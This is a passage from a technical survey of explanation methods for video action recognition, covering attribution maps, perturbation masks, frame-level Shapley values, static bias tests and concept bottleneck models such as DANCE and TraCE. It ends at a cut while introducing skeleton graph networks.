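A contrastive version repeats the process with the weights of the final layer negated and subtracts the second map from the first. For surfing, the plain version highlights the surfer and the contrastive one highlights the waves. To find when an action happens, Bargal and colleagues start at the frame whose contrastive scores have the highest sum and extend the window in both directions until they reach a frame with a negative sum. Each map adds up to 1 over the clip, so the contrastive scores add up to 0. Unless every frame's sum is exactly 0, some frames must have negative sums, so the procedure will exclude part of the clip even if it shows surfing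 from beginning to end.

In artificial videos that joined two actions, the contrastive version found 65-frame actions with an average precision of 62.0 per cent without being given their length. A simple rule that marked every step where the class probability was at least 0.5 reached 35.7 per cent. For 11-frame actions, the two methods reached only 4.1 and 3.4 per cent. On real, untrimmed videos from the THUMOS14 dataset, the frame with the highest score lay within the action 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent for the frame with the highest class probability and 57.3 per cent for a random frame. Combining the two methods gave 77.4 per cent, but the paper doesn't explain how they were combined. If a hit by either one counted, some of the gain would come from having two guesses.

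Other action recognisers use three-dimensional convolutions, which slide a small block of weights through time as well as across the picture. Their feature maps are blocks too. Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Tubes*, add these blocks up in much the same way as Grad-CAM. The weights come from the prediction layer, according to Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*:

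M(t, i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ(t, i, j)

Here Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, wₖ is its weight for the class, and t is time. The map takes almost no computation, but the network reduces resolution in time as well as in space. In one network that Uchiyama and colleagues tested, a clip of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels becomes a grid of 1 by 4 by 4 cells. Any map from this layer is identical in every frame, so it can't show when the decisive moment occurred.

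### Masks that change smoothly

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, instead search for a small part of the video that is enough to keep the class score high. Their method, STEP, extends the learned masks described earlier to video, with blur in place of whatever the mask hides. The user fixes the share of the video to keep, and the software adjusts the mask to raise the score. To enforce the share, it sorts all the mask values and compares them with a template of ones followed by zeros:

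area penalty = Σ (sorted mask value − template value)²

This penalty doesn't depend on where the ones in the mask are, so the search could keep a large region in one frame and nothing in the next, which would break up any movement. Li and colleagues therefore average the mask over small ellipsoids in space and time and apply the same penalty to the averages.

For example, a mask that keeps one pixel in three of six frames might flicker (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) or stay steady (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The area penalty is 0 for both. Averages over three neighbouring frames are 2/3, 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 for the flickering mask and 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 for the steady one. When these averages are sorted from largest to smallest and compared with a template of 1, 1, 0, 0, the summed squared differences give penalties of 0.44 and 0.22, so the search favours the steady mask.

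The smoothness penalty worked best with ellipsoids eight frames long. On UCF101-24, a dataset of 24 sports and other actions, it raised the insertion score for R(2+1)D, a network with three-dimensional convolutions, from 0.761 to 0.805. The gain for a recurrent network was only 0.009. The penalty also assumes that the evidence is smooth. This suits a diver who is visible throughout a fall, but eight frames is half of a 16-frame clip, which is long for an action that depends on the instant when a lid clicks shut.

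The final map is the smoothed sum of four masks, which keep 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the video. A high value therefore means that a region belongs to several small sufficient sets. It doesn't measure how much the region added to the score.

### Occlusion that follows movement

Uchiyama and colleagues also use sliding occlusion, but their hidden squares move with the scene. Their method, AOSA, places squares at regular intervals in the first frame (196 in one set-up), then shifts each one using optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between frames. A square over a runner's chest stays there as the runner crosses the picture. A square disappears if its centre leaves the picture.

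Hiding a single square may remove too little to affect the score, so AOSA combines each square with the three whose movements are most similar. It measures similarity by the angle between their movements over the whole clip, regardless of position or speed. This can group the parts of one body, but when the camera pans, nearly everything moves in the same direction and the choice of squares becomes almost arbitrary.

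The map is a weighted sum of the masks:

S = (1/N) Σᵢ f(Ωᵢ ⊙ V) Ωᵢ

V is the video, and Ωᵢ is 1 where mask i leaves it visible and 0 where it hides it. Unlike RISE, the formula doesn't correct for how often each pixel is visible. Suppose four masks give scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. A region that only the first mask hides gets (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.675, and a region that only the second mask hides gets 0.5, so the first region correctly ranks higher. But a region that no mask hides gets 2.9/4 = 0.725, the highest value. This could happen to a person who walks in after the first frame, or to a part of the room that comes into view as the camera turns. If the software follows the printed formula, such regions look important because no mask hid them.

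Each moving square also covers its object whenever the object is in view, so AOSA tests where the evidence is but hardly tests when it occurs.

AOSA took 0.73 seconds per map, compared with 18.7 for STEP and 0.02 for Grad-CAM. A faster variant takes 0.30 seconds by replacing the repeated runs with the gradient multiplied by the change in each pixel. Unlike the full method, this variant can assign no importance to a region that matters, because the gradient is close to zero where small changes to the input barely affect the model's output.

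### The Element Shapley Value

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) addresses timing directly by giving each whole frame one score, the Element Shapley Value. This score applies the Shapley formula to frames, averaging how much the class score changes when a frame is added to each possible subsequence of the other frames. For frame 2, for example, one of these changes is the difference between the class score for frames 1, 2 and 4 and the class score for frames 1 and 4. The frames always keep their original order.

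The order of frames can change a model's score for an action. Suppose a model distinguishes only "closing a door" from "opening a door", and the two classes are equally common. In one clip, the door is open in the first two frames and shut in the last. The score for "closing" is 0.5 with no frames, one frame or both open-door frames visible. It is 1 if an open-door frame comes before the shut-door frame, and 0 if the order is reversed.

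The three frames can become visible in six orders. The shut-door frame raises the score by 0.5 whenever an open-door frame is already visible, which happens in four of the six orders, so its value is 0.333. Each open-door frame raises the score by 0.5 in only one order, when the shut-door frame appears first and it appears second, so its value is 0.083.

| Frame | Effect of hiding it alone | Element Shapley Value | Element Shapley Value, video reversed |
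|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Door open | 0 | 0.083 | −0.083 |
| Door shut | 0.5 | 0.333 | −0.333 |

When the clip is played backwards, the same frames count against "closing". Hiding one frame at a time does not show that the open door matters, because each open-door frame has a copy that stays visible. The Shapley value gives these frames some credit but splits it between them. With seven open-door frames instead of two, each would get 0.009 and the shut-door frame 0.438. A low value may therefore mean only that the software sampled many similar frames.

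#### Running a model on fewer frames

Most action recognisers expect a fixed number of frames. Other methods fill the gaps by repeating a neighbouring frame or inserting an average one, which can produce unnatural videos. Price and Damen leave frames out altogether. TSN, one of the two models they study, averages information from separate frames and accepts any number of them. The other, TRN, relates frames to one another, so they trained a separate small classifier for each length from one to eight frames, using frame features from a published version of TRN. The score of a sequence X is then the average over all these lengths, and within each length over all subsequences. For up to eight frames, software can build it up from shorter sequences:

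f(X) = (1/n) [ fₙ(X) + (n − 1) × average f(X without one frame) ]

Here n is the number of frames and fₙ is the classifier for that length. The values explain this assembled model, not the published TRN. The assembled model is built so that an eighth of its score for an eight-frame video comes from single frames, where order can't matter.

#### Cost that grows linearly

The number of subsequences doubles with every added frame. On one graphics card, exact values for TRN took 0.08 seconds for 8 frames and 6.8 seconds for 16. For longer videos, Price and Damen sample. The software starts with all single frames, extends each by one more frame, and keeps at most m of the resulting pairs at random. It extends these pairs to triples, and so on up to the full video. It then computes

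φᵢ = (1/n) Σₛ [ average score with frame i at length s − average score without it at length s − 1 ]

where s runs from 1 to n. With m fixed, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to the number of frames. A video of 49 frames needs about 49,000 evaluations, while an exact calculation would need over 10¹⁴. On 1,000 videos of 16 frames, four rounds with m = 256 covered less than 19 per cent of the subsequences and gave values that correlated at 0.99 with the exact ones. These are fast evaluations, because the software extracts the features of each frame only once and reruns only the part that combines them. A network that mixes space and time from its first layer would need a full run each time.

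#### Supporting and distracting frames

Price and Damen tested the method on Something-Something v2, a dataset of short clips with 174 classes such as "plugging something into something". Many of these classes depend on the order of events. They call a frame supporting if its value for the correct class is positive, and distracting if its value is zero or less. For TRN, about four of every eight frames lowered the score on average. They could discard six of the eight and keep the model's accuracy.

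Removing the four lowest-ranked frames raised accuracy by 20 per cent with the Element Shapley Value, compared with 8 per cent with Grad-CAM and 7 per cent with Integrated Gradients. As Price and Damen point out, this doesn't offer a way to improve a deployed model, because the ranking uses the correct answer. Removing a frame that counts against the correct class will tend to make the prediction correct. The test also suits the Element Shapley Value, which computes its values by removing frames. The results do show that using every frame can reduce accuracy, and the share of supporting frames fell as the sequences got longer.

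Which frames mattered most depended on the action. Late frames mattered most for "plugging something into something", because they distinguish it from plugging something in and pulling it straight out. Early frames contributed most for moving two objects apart. Across all classes, TRN's most supporting or most distracting frame was often the first or the last, although frames in the middle had higher values on average.

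Subtracting a frame's value for the predicted class from its value for the correct class helps explain a mistake. In one misclassified clip, someone plugs a cable into a laptop and pulls it out again. The frames where the cable goes in supported both the correct class and the predicted one. The frame where it comes out supported the correct class, but not strongly enough to change the prediction.

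The Element Shapley Value agreed less with other methods on TRN, the model that relates frames, than on TSN. Its values correlated at 0.60 with those of Integrated Gradients and 0.56 with those of Grad-CAM on TRN, compared with 0.85 and 0.89 on TSN. In a clip of a cupboard, all three methods highlighted the first frame, where the door is open, but only the Element Shapley Value also highlighted the moment just after it closed.

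### How reliable the video tests are

Deletion and insertion carry over to video, but Li and colleagues found that versions of these tests rank methods differently. They therefore designed a check on the tests. For each pair of videos p and q, they compute the rank correlation ρ between the scores of the same attribution methods, then take a weighted average:

α = Σ wₚ w_q ρₚq / Σ wₚ w_q

The weight wₚ is the share of methods that beat a random map on video p. Deletion was far less reliable than insertion. In the deletion test, random maps beat Grad-CAM on average, although people found the videos with randomly deleted pixels easier to recognise. The researchers conclude that scattered holes disrupt the network wherever they are.

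Discarding deletion on this evidence is reasonable, but a high α doesn't prove that insertion measures faithfulness. A test that always favoured smooth maps would also rank methods consistently and get a high α. The comparison with random maps affects α less than it seems to, because equal weights cancel out. If only one method in five beat the random map on each video, α would be the same as if all of them did.

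Li and colleagues themselves observe that smooth maps tend to do well on insertion, and STEP produces smooth maps by design. On R(2+1)D, STEP led on UCF101-24 with 0.80, ahead of 0.75 for a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients and 0.74 for Grad-CAM. But on a subset of Something-Something, the dataset where timing should matter most, Grad-CAM led with 0.54 and STEP reached only 0.39, even though Grad-CAM has just two time steps for 16 frames on this network. Li and colleagues infer that the network may depend on regions that are continuous in space and time. The test may also contribute to Grad-CAM's lead, because a map with two time steps reveals the same area for about eight frames in a row and leaves the movement inside it intact, while a finer map may reveal pieces that flicker.

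The methods' scores differed less on the recurrent network. On Something-Something, all ten methods scored between 0.20 and 0.25, compared with 0.12 for random maps, but this network classified only 42 per cent of the clips correctly.

### Rankings on video

*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* and the AOSA paper both report insertion scores for R(2+1)D on UCF101. The two papers use networks of different depths, and the first paper uses 24 of the dataset's 101 classes.

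| Method | Li and colleagues | Uchiyama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.73 | 0.28 |

STEP and Grad-CAM swap ranks between the two studies, and SmoothGrad falls from nearly tied to last by a wide margin. Much of this may be because the studies added pixels in different units. Li and colleagues added patches of 7 by 7 pixels, or superpixels of similar size, whereas Uchiyama and colleagues describe adding pixels in order of importance. SmoothGrad marks scattered pixels, which are hard for a network to use until the neighbouring pixels are added.

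Uchiyama and colleagues rank methods by insertion score minus deletion score. AOSA came first for both networks on UCF101 and on Kinetics-700, which has 700 actions. On Kinetics-400, with the video transformer TimeSformer, SmoothGrad scored 0.075, the fast variant of AOSA 0.072, Grad-CAM 0.071 and attention rollout 0.043. These gaps are too small to show much about which method is better. STEP's Kinetics-400 results are identical to three decimal places for TimeSformer and SlowFast, the other network tested there, probably because of a copying error.

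*REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the three comparisons. It adapts six methods that hide parts of the input to video and compares them with Grad-CAM, Saliency Tubes and two versions of AOSA. Video LIME and Video Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, divide the clip into about 200 regions of similar pixels that extend through time. Video RISE uses a grid with 4 steps in time and 7 by 7 cells in space. Video SOS hides a block that slides through the clip, Video LOCO hides one region at a time, and Video UP hides all regions but one. All six methods blur the hidden parts and fade the edges, because black patches disturbed the networks too much.

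The researchers used 30 videos each from the datasets Kinetics-400, UCF101 and ETRI-Activity3D, the last of which shows everyday activities at home. TimeSformer and two convolutional networks, TANet and TPN, had classified all the videos correctly. The table shows the best method for each test.

| Test | TANet | TPN | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | Video LIME, 0.17 | Video LIME, 0.15 | Video LIME, 0.19 |
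| Insertion | Video LIME, 0.77 | Video LIME, 0.76 | Video LIME, 0.81 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | Video RISE, 3% | Video RISE, 6% | Video RISE, 1% |
| Pointing Game | Video RISE and Video SOS, 40% | Video SOS, 53% | Video LOCO, 43% |

Average drop blurs each part of the video, more strongly where the attribution is lower, and measures how far the model's score falls. A map with high values almost everywhere causes little blurring, so it does well without singling out any part of the video. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also suspect a bias in this test, but they think it favours sparse maps, which would cause more blurring according to their own description of the test.

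AOSA no longer led in this study. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.25 on TANet and 0.23 on TPN, below Grad-CAM's 0.32 and 0.49 and Saliency Tubes' 0.50 and 0.54. The deletion and insertion tests in *REVEX* remove regions by blurring, the same way the six adapted methods do, which gives those methods an advantage over AOSA. This advantage can't explain why AOSA also scored below Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM doesn't remove any regions.

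The three studies therefore give no common ranking. Video LIME led on deletion and insertion for all three networks, so it is a sensible first choice for finding regions whose removal changes the score, but no other study here tested it. TimeSformer is the only transformer in these comparisons, and none of them includes a model that answers questions about video in text. Grad-CAM failed on EfficientViT, so rankings from older networks may not hold for newer designs. The studies also disagree about whether Grad-CAM works with TimeSformer. Gaya-Morey and colleagues left it out as incompatible, while Uchiyama and colleagues report results for it.

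The Pointing Game results in *REVEX* come from only 30 videos with boxes around the people, so a score of 40 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points. Video LOCO's lead on TimeSformer is 13 hits to 10. In one clip of cricket bowling, several methods marked the wicket as most important, but it lies outside the box around the bowler, so the test counts those maps as misses.

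## Separating movement from scene in action explanations

An attribution map for a video shows where the evidence is, but not whether it is movement or appearance. In *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024) applied Grad-CAM to Video Swin, a video transformer, to explain the class "playing tennis". The map highlighted the moving rackets in one clip, and the court but not the players in another. In the second clip, the network may have relied on the court itself or on a swing seen against it, because late layers mix information between positions. Even if a map highlighted the player, the network might have used the movement of the arm, or only a posture that a single photograph would show.

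### How much models rely on still evidence

In *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025) use "static bias" to mean a model's tendency to rely on still cues instead of human movement. They call it background bias when those cues come from the background, and single-frame bias when the model can name the action from one frame.

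Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, measured background bias with videos that show a person performing one action on a background from a different action, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. Each model chose from five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three unrelated ones. Random guessing would pick each answer 20 per cent of the time.

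| Model | Input | Chose the person's action | Chose the background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only, an action classifier | Several frames | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | Middle frame | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2, a similar model | Middle frame | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model | Several frames | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | Several frames | 45.7% | 48.4% |

All five models chose the action that matched the background more often than the one the person was performing. Within the InternVL3 family, larger models recognised the person's action more often but made almost as many background errors. Giving a model more frames improved both. The bias depends on how distinctive the background is. When CLIP had to choose among 400 classes, it answered "presenting weather forecast" for 89 per cent of the videos with a weather studio behind the person, but never answered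 "playing clarinet" for videos with a background from that class.

Relying on the background can help a model recognise actions. A version of Slow-Only that was given only the cut-out person was correct on 23.5 per cent of ordinary videos from 50 classes, compared with 49.9 per cent for the version given the whole picture. The test with swapped backgrounds can't separate movement from posture, because the cut-out person includes both.

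Shuffling the frames comes closer to isolating movement, because it keeps every still image and removes only the order. *Video-Index* (2026) tested two vision-language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that with shuffled frames they kept a median of 96 per cent of their full-video accuracy across 51 benchmarks. But a single frame came close to the reference result on only 8 of 78 benchmarks. The models therefore usually needed more than one frame but rarely needed the frames in order. This may reflect the benchmarks as much as the models, since a question such as what a person is holding can be answered without knowing the order of the frames. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that repeating one frame throughout the clip consistently lowered performance on a different kind of task, judging simple physical events.

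### Subtracting the relevance of a frozen clip

These experiments measure static bias over a whole dataset. To separate movement from still evidence in one prediction, Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions*, compare two attribution maps for each frame. They compute both with deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation. One map comes from the real clip. For the other, they fill a whole clip with copies of the same frame, which removes all movement. The difference is the relevance they attribute to movement:

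movement relevance of frame t = R(real clip, frame t) − R(frame t repeated)

Hiley and colleagues repeat each frame to fill a whole clip, because filling the rest with black would create a sudden change that looks like movement. A 16-frame clip therefore needs 16 extra explanations.

Their three-dimensional convolutional network classified 75 per cent of the UCF-101 validation videos correctly. In a clip of a man doing pull-ups, the ordinary map marked most of the scene as relevant, especially its edges. After the subtraction, the man's head and the core of his body stayed positive, while the metal frame, the background and the video's watermark became negative. Most of the movement relevance fell on frames at the top and bottom of the exercise, where the man changes direction. In a clip of a tennis serve, it fell on the ball and the player's upper body rather than the lawn.

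A negative value after subtraction means only that a region received more relevance in the frozen clip than in the real one. Suppose the bar has a relevance of 3 in the real clip and 4 in the frozen one, while the man's body has 5 and 2. Subtraction gives −1 for the bar and 3 for the body, even though the bar supported "pull-ups" in both clips.

The subtraction can also miss movement that the network can use. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 for "tennis" if it detects either a court or a swing. Freezing the clip removes the swing, but the court keeps the score at 1. If both maps conserve relevance, they have the same total, so the movement relevance adds up to about zero. The same problem occurs in the boat example, where either the bow or the sail is enough.

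Hiley and colleagues call their method an approximation. When they froze four frames of the pull-up clip, the network predicted wall push-ups for one, a golf swing for another and a weightlifting movement for the other two. The second map therefore explains the score for "pull-ups" in a clip that the network assigns to another class. In these frames, the still relevance for "pull-ups" was higher than the relevance in the real clip, so it can't be part of that relevance. The changed predictions are good evidence, independent of both maps, that the network needed more than one still frame.

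### Learning which frames to freeze

Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Video Features*, search for the stretch of a clip where movement matters most. They adapt Fong and Vedaldi's learned masks to time, with one mask value mₜ between 0 and 1 for each frame. A value of 1 replaces the frame with the one before it:

new frame t = (1 − mₜ) × frame t + mₜ × new frame (t − 1)

For eight frames with the mask on frames 4 to 6, the network receives frames 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 7, 8. The software looks for the mask that minimises

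L = λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ TV(m) + f(masked clip)

The first term keeps the mask small and the last is the class score to be lowered, as in Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks. TV grows with every jump between neighbouring mask values, so the second term favours unbroken stretches. The researchers also test playing the masked frames backwards, which in this example gives 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 4, 7, 8. This keeps all the still images and changes only the direction of movement within the stretch.

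They used the masks to compare I3D, a network with three-dimensional convolutions, with a recurrent convolutional network on two datasets, Something-Something and KTH. KTH has six actions, such as clapping and running, filmed against plain backgrounds. The table gives averages.

| Measure | I3D | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Mask length, Something-Something (of 16 frames) | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| Mask length, KTH (of 32 frames) | 10.6 | 15.2 |
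| Score when reversed minus score when frozen, Something-Something | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Score when reversed minus score when frozen, KTH | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D reacts to shorter, more specific events than the recurrent network does. They suggest this is because I3D compresses time before its final layer, while the recurrent network passes on its states from the entire clip. Reversing the frames hurt I3D less than freezing them did. In one clip of two objects moving apart, I3D's score fell from 0.994 to 0.083 when the frames were frozen, but only to 0.856 when they were reversed.

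I3D does respond to direction, though. When the researchers reversed entire Something-Something clips, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.43 to 0.09, and the recurrent network's fell from 0.23 to 0.05. On KTH, both lost only 0.06. A reversed clip of "moving something up" shows something moving down, so a model that named the new direction correctly would be marked wrong. The drops show that both networks distinguish directions on Something-Something. A short reversal in the middle of a clip may matter less because the frames before and after it still show the overall direction.

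The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the models treat time, because I3D is also larger, with about 12.5 million parameters to the recurrent network's 1.3 million, and was much more accurate overall. The researchers limited the Something-Something masks to 11 classes on which the two models performed more similarly, but I3D still performed better on all of them.

Freezing can also remove the person along with the movement. In a KTH clip of running, both masks covered the frames in which the runner was visible. If the last frame before the mask shows an empty field, freezing removes the runner, and the score would fall even for a model that relied only on posture. Reversal avoids this, but it has no effect on movements that look the same in both directions. For a clapping clip, I3D's score stayed at 0.999 when the masked frames were reversed but dropped to 0.026 when they were frozen.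 The recurrent network's score hardly changed either way, so it may have recognised clapping from posture or from the few unmasked frames.

### Testing an existing model for moving concepts

Saha and colleagues address the tennis case by asking whether a named property, or concept, affects the class score. Their method, Video-TCAV, extends TCAV, a concept test for image classifiers. It starts with example clips of a concept, such as a moving racket, and a set of other clips for comparison. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the activations of one layer in the network. The direction at right angles to its boundary, v, then represents the concept. For each tennis clip, the software computes how fast the score would change in that direction:

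sensitivity = ∇f(a) · v

Here *a* is the list of the layer's activations. The concept's score is the share of clips with a positive sensitivity, so if 24 of 30 clips have one, the score is 0.8.

Saha and colleagues used an object detector to cut out players, rackets and balls. For the still version of a concept, they repeated one cropped picture to make a video. For the moving version, they tracked the same object from frame to frame. They tested these concepts on three layers of Video Swin with 30 tennis clips. Still concepts were hard to distinguish from random ones in the early layers, and the random concept kept some importance even in the last layer. With moving concepts, the random one had negligible importance in the last layer. When they compared the two versions of one concept directly, only the moving version was important in the last layer.

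That last result is less decisive than it looks. The comparison trains a classifier for each concept against the rest of its group. If a group contains only the still and the moving version, the two directions are exact opposites, so every clip that counts for one counts against the other. Even a small difference would then produce scores of 1 and 0 if it went the same way in every clip. The direction for the moving version may also represent movement in general rather than a swing, since frozen videos are unlike anything in the training data. Comparing a moving racket with another moving object would help settle this. The experiments cover only one class and one network, but they test an existing network without changing it.

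### How DANCE builds concepts into the model

Concept bottleneck models take a different approach and compute their class scores from concepts. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents one for action recognition, called DANCE, which has separate concepts for motion, objects and scenes.

The motion concepts come from skeletons because movements are hard to describe in words. For each training video, the software picks key frames where the pixels change, takes a short clip around each one and runs the pose model ViTPose on every frame of the clip. It discards pose sequences in which the confidence scores were low or the joints jumped. It groups similar sequences from all the training videos, and each group becomes a motion concept. A user sees the concept as a typical moving skeleton, without clothes or background. A training video gets the label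 1 for a concept if any of its sequences belongs to that group, and 0 otherwise.

For objects and scenes, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o list the objects and places that commonly go with each action. A vision-language model then measured how similar each video was to each phrase on the list, and the researchers used these similarities as labels, so no person had to label any concepts.

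The features x come from VideoMAE, a video transformer whose parameters stay fixed. Two linear layers turn them into class scores:

z = W_C x and s = W_A z

The first layer learns to predict the concept labels, giving an activation zₖ for each concept. Training then freezes that layer and fits the second layer to predict the action, with a penalty that pushes most of the second layer's weights to zero. The contribution of concept k to class c is the concept's activation times its weight for that class, zₖ × w_ck. The class score is the sum of these contributions, plus any constant term.

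Suppose a clip activates three concepts, and the model has to choose between a tennis swing and a baseball swing.

| Concept | Activation | Weight, tennis | Contribution, tennis | Weight, baseball | Contribution, baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging skeleton | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Racket | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Tennis court | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | −1.0 | −0.80 |
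| Class score | | | 3.50 | | 0.75 |

With only these two classes, softmax gives tennis a share of 0.94. The swing makes the largest contribution, so an explanation that lists the top concepts would put movement first. But the swing adds the same amount to both classes, so explaining why the model chose tennis over baseball requires the difference between the two columns of contributions. Of the 2.75 points that separate the classes, the court accounts for 2.0 and the racket for 0.75. Setting the court's activation to zero would still leave tennis ahead, with a share of 0.68.

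Lee and colleagues use such edits to correct mistakes. Their model labelled a cricket shot as table tennis because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and classified it correctly once they switched that concept off. They also tested the model on UCF-101 videos with altered backgrounds. For volleyball spiking, a suitable motion concept was active, but its weight in the second layer was zero. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one. The zero weight is a clear sign of static bias in that class, because the model had learned to recognise the spike without using that movement.

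### What DANCE costs in accuracy

Lee and colleagues compared DANCE on four datasets with an ordinary model built on the same VideoMAE features. In *TraCE*, an overlapping group, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), later repeated two of these comparisons and added two datasets, averaging over five training runs. The new datasets are NTU Mutual, which shows interactions between two people, and Chiral SSv2, a part of Something-Something in which the direction of movement matters.

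| Dataset | Source | Ordinary model | DANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | DANCE paper | 89.7% | 91.1% |
| Penn Action | DANCE paper | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| HAA-100 | DANCE paper | 73.5% | 70.7% |
| UCF-101 | DANCE paper | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| KTH | TraCE paper | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| UCF-101 | TraCE paper | 89.8% | 89.0% |
| NTU Mutual | TraCE paper | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Chiral SSv2 | TraCE paper | 86.6% | 81.7% |

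In the repeated comparison, the gain on KTH shrank from 1.4 points to 0.2, which is within the variation between runs. The loss on UCF-101 stayed just under one point. The largest loss, 4.9 points, is on the dataset that depends most on how objects move.

The skeletons help. On HAA-100, a model with the same object and scene concepts, but with motion phrases written by GPT-4o instead of skeletons, reached only 65.3 per cent. Phrases may be enough for long activities made up of recognisable steps. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima, 2026) scores text concepts for each segment of a cooking video and passes the sequence to a transformer. This model reached 89.5 per cent, compared with 90.7 for an ordinary model. But its concepts interact inside the transformer, so the prediction is no longer a simple sum of their contributions.

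*TraCE* attributes DANCE's loss on Chiral SSv2 to its vocabulary, because a skeleton can't represent a bottle sliding across a table or one person's push moving another. The TraCE method therefore uses optical flow to follow points from frame to frame and groups similar paths into concepts, regardless of what is moving. It reached 84.9 per cent on Chiral SSv2. In a check against annotated boxes, 63.5 per cent of the support for its top ten concepts lay on the object being handled, compared with 7.6 per cent for DANCE.

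### Whether concept scores mean what their labels say

DANCE explains its own predictions, not those of the ordinary model it replaces. The two share the same video features but have different final stages, so they can reach the same answer for different reasons. An engineer therefore can't use DANCE to find out why an action recogniser already in use mistook a cricket shot for table tennis. Video-TCAV or the tests with frozen and reversed clips are more suitable for that. Where the loss of accuracy is acceptable, the engineer can use DANCE in place of the existing model. Its concept contributions then describe the actual calculation from concepts to classes, without the uncertainty of an attribution map.

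Even then, the explanation covers only the last step. DANCE uses skeletons to make the training labels, but it computes the motion activation for a new video from VideoMAE's features, not from a skeleton. If a certain swing almost always occurs on a tennis court in the training videos, the first layer can learn to predict "swing" partly from the court. The explanation would then show a moving skeleton even though part of the evidence was the static court.

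A related problem is leakage, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes as concepts carrying information that helps to predict the class but doesn't fit the concept's meaning. Suppose the predicted score for "court" is usually 0.9 in tennis videos and 0.6 in badminton videos. The correct label is "yes" for both sports, but a classifier can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. One test for leakage is to train one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores. If the second predicts the class better, the scores carry extra information. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) similarly compares continuous scores with rounded ones for bird photographs.

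DANCE's formulas allow leakage. Both layers are linear, so together they form a single linear classifier on the features, W_A W_C x. With two features, suppose "swing" is x₁ + x₂ and "court" is x₁ − x₂. A class that depends only on x₁ can then have the score 0.5 × swing + 0.5 × court, and the explanation would name both concepts even though the score uses only x₁, which is neither concept. If there are at least as many independent concepts as features, the second layer can reproduce any linear classifier on the features. The penalty on its weights makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

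*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that restricting a model to its concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy. This is a good reason to tolerate some leakage in a model chosen for its predictions, but a person who reads "court: 0.9" still can't tell what else the number encodes.

A better reply is to test whether a concept behaves as its label implies, as *TraCE* does for direction. It gave each motion concept a direction, based on the paths in its group, and then removed equal numbers of concepts from the model. Removing those that matched the true direction lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 56.9 per cent. Removing those for the opposite direction, or random ones that didn't match the true direction, left it at about 82 per cent. The model therefore depends on the matching concepts, but leaky scores could produce the same pattern if they encoded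 the class through still cues.

Playing the clips backwards is a stronger check, because the reversed clip contains the same still images. With the labels swapped to the opposite direction, TraCE was consistent on 79.2 per cent of the clips, so still images alone can't explain most of its answers. The figure was only 63.1 per cent when the researchers rotated the picture by 90 degrees, though rotation also makes the scenes look unusual. When Lee and colleagues reversed a clip of a person bowing, DANCE changed its prediction to "burpee" and its top concepts to skeletons that appear to be standing up.

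## Explaining action recognition from skeletons

DANCE uses skeletons only to label its motion concepts and classifies from video features. The network by Yan and colleagues receives only skeletons, so its output can't be explained by the background, such as a tennis court. Explanations identify joints in particular frames instead of pixels. A clip of 300 frames with 25 joints each has 7,500 such positions, far fewer than the pixels in even a short video, and each is easy to describe, for example as "left knee, two seconds in".

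### How a graph network classifies a movement

*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the skeleton as a graph. Joints are its nodes, bones are its edges, and further edges connect each joint to itself in the next frame. In every layer, the network replaces the numbers at a joint with a weighted sum over that joint and its neighbours:

new xᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ W xⱼ

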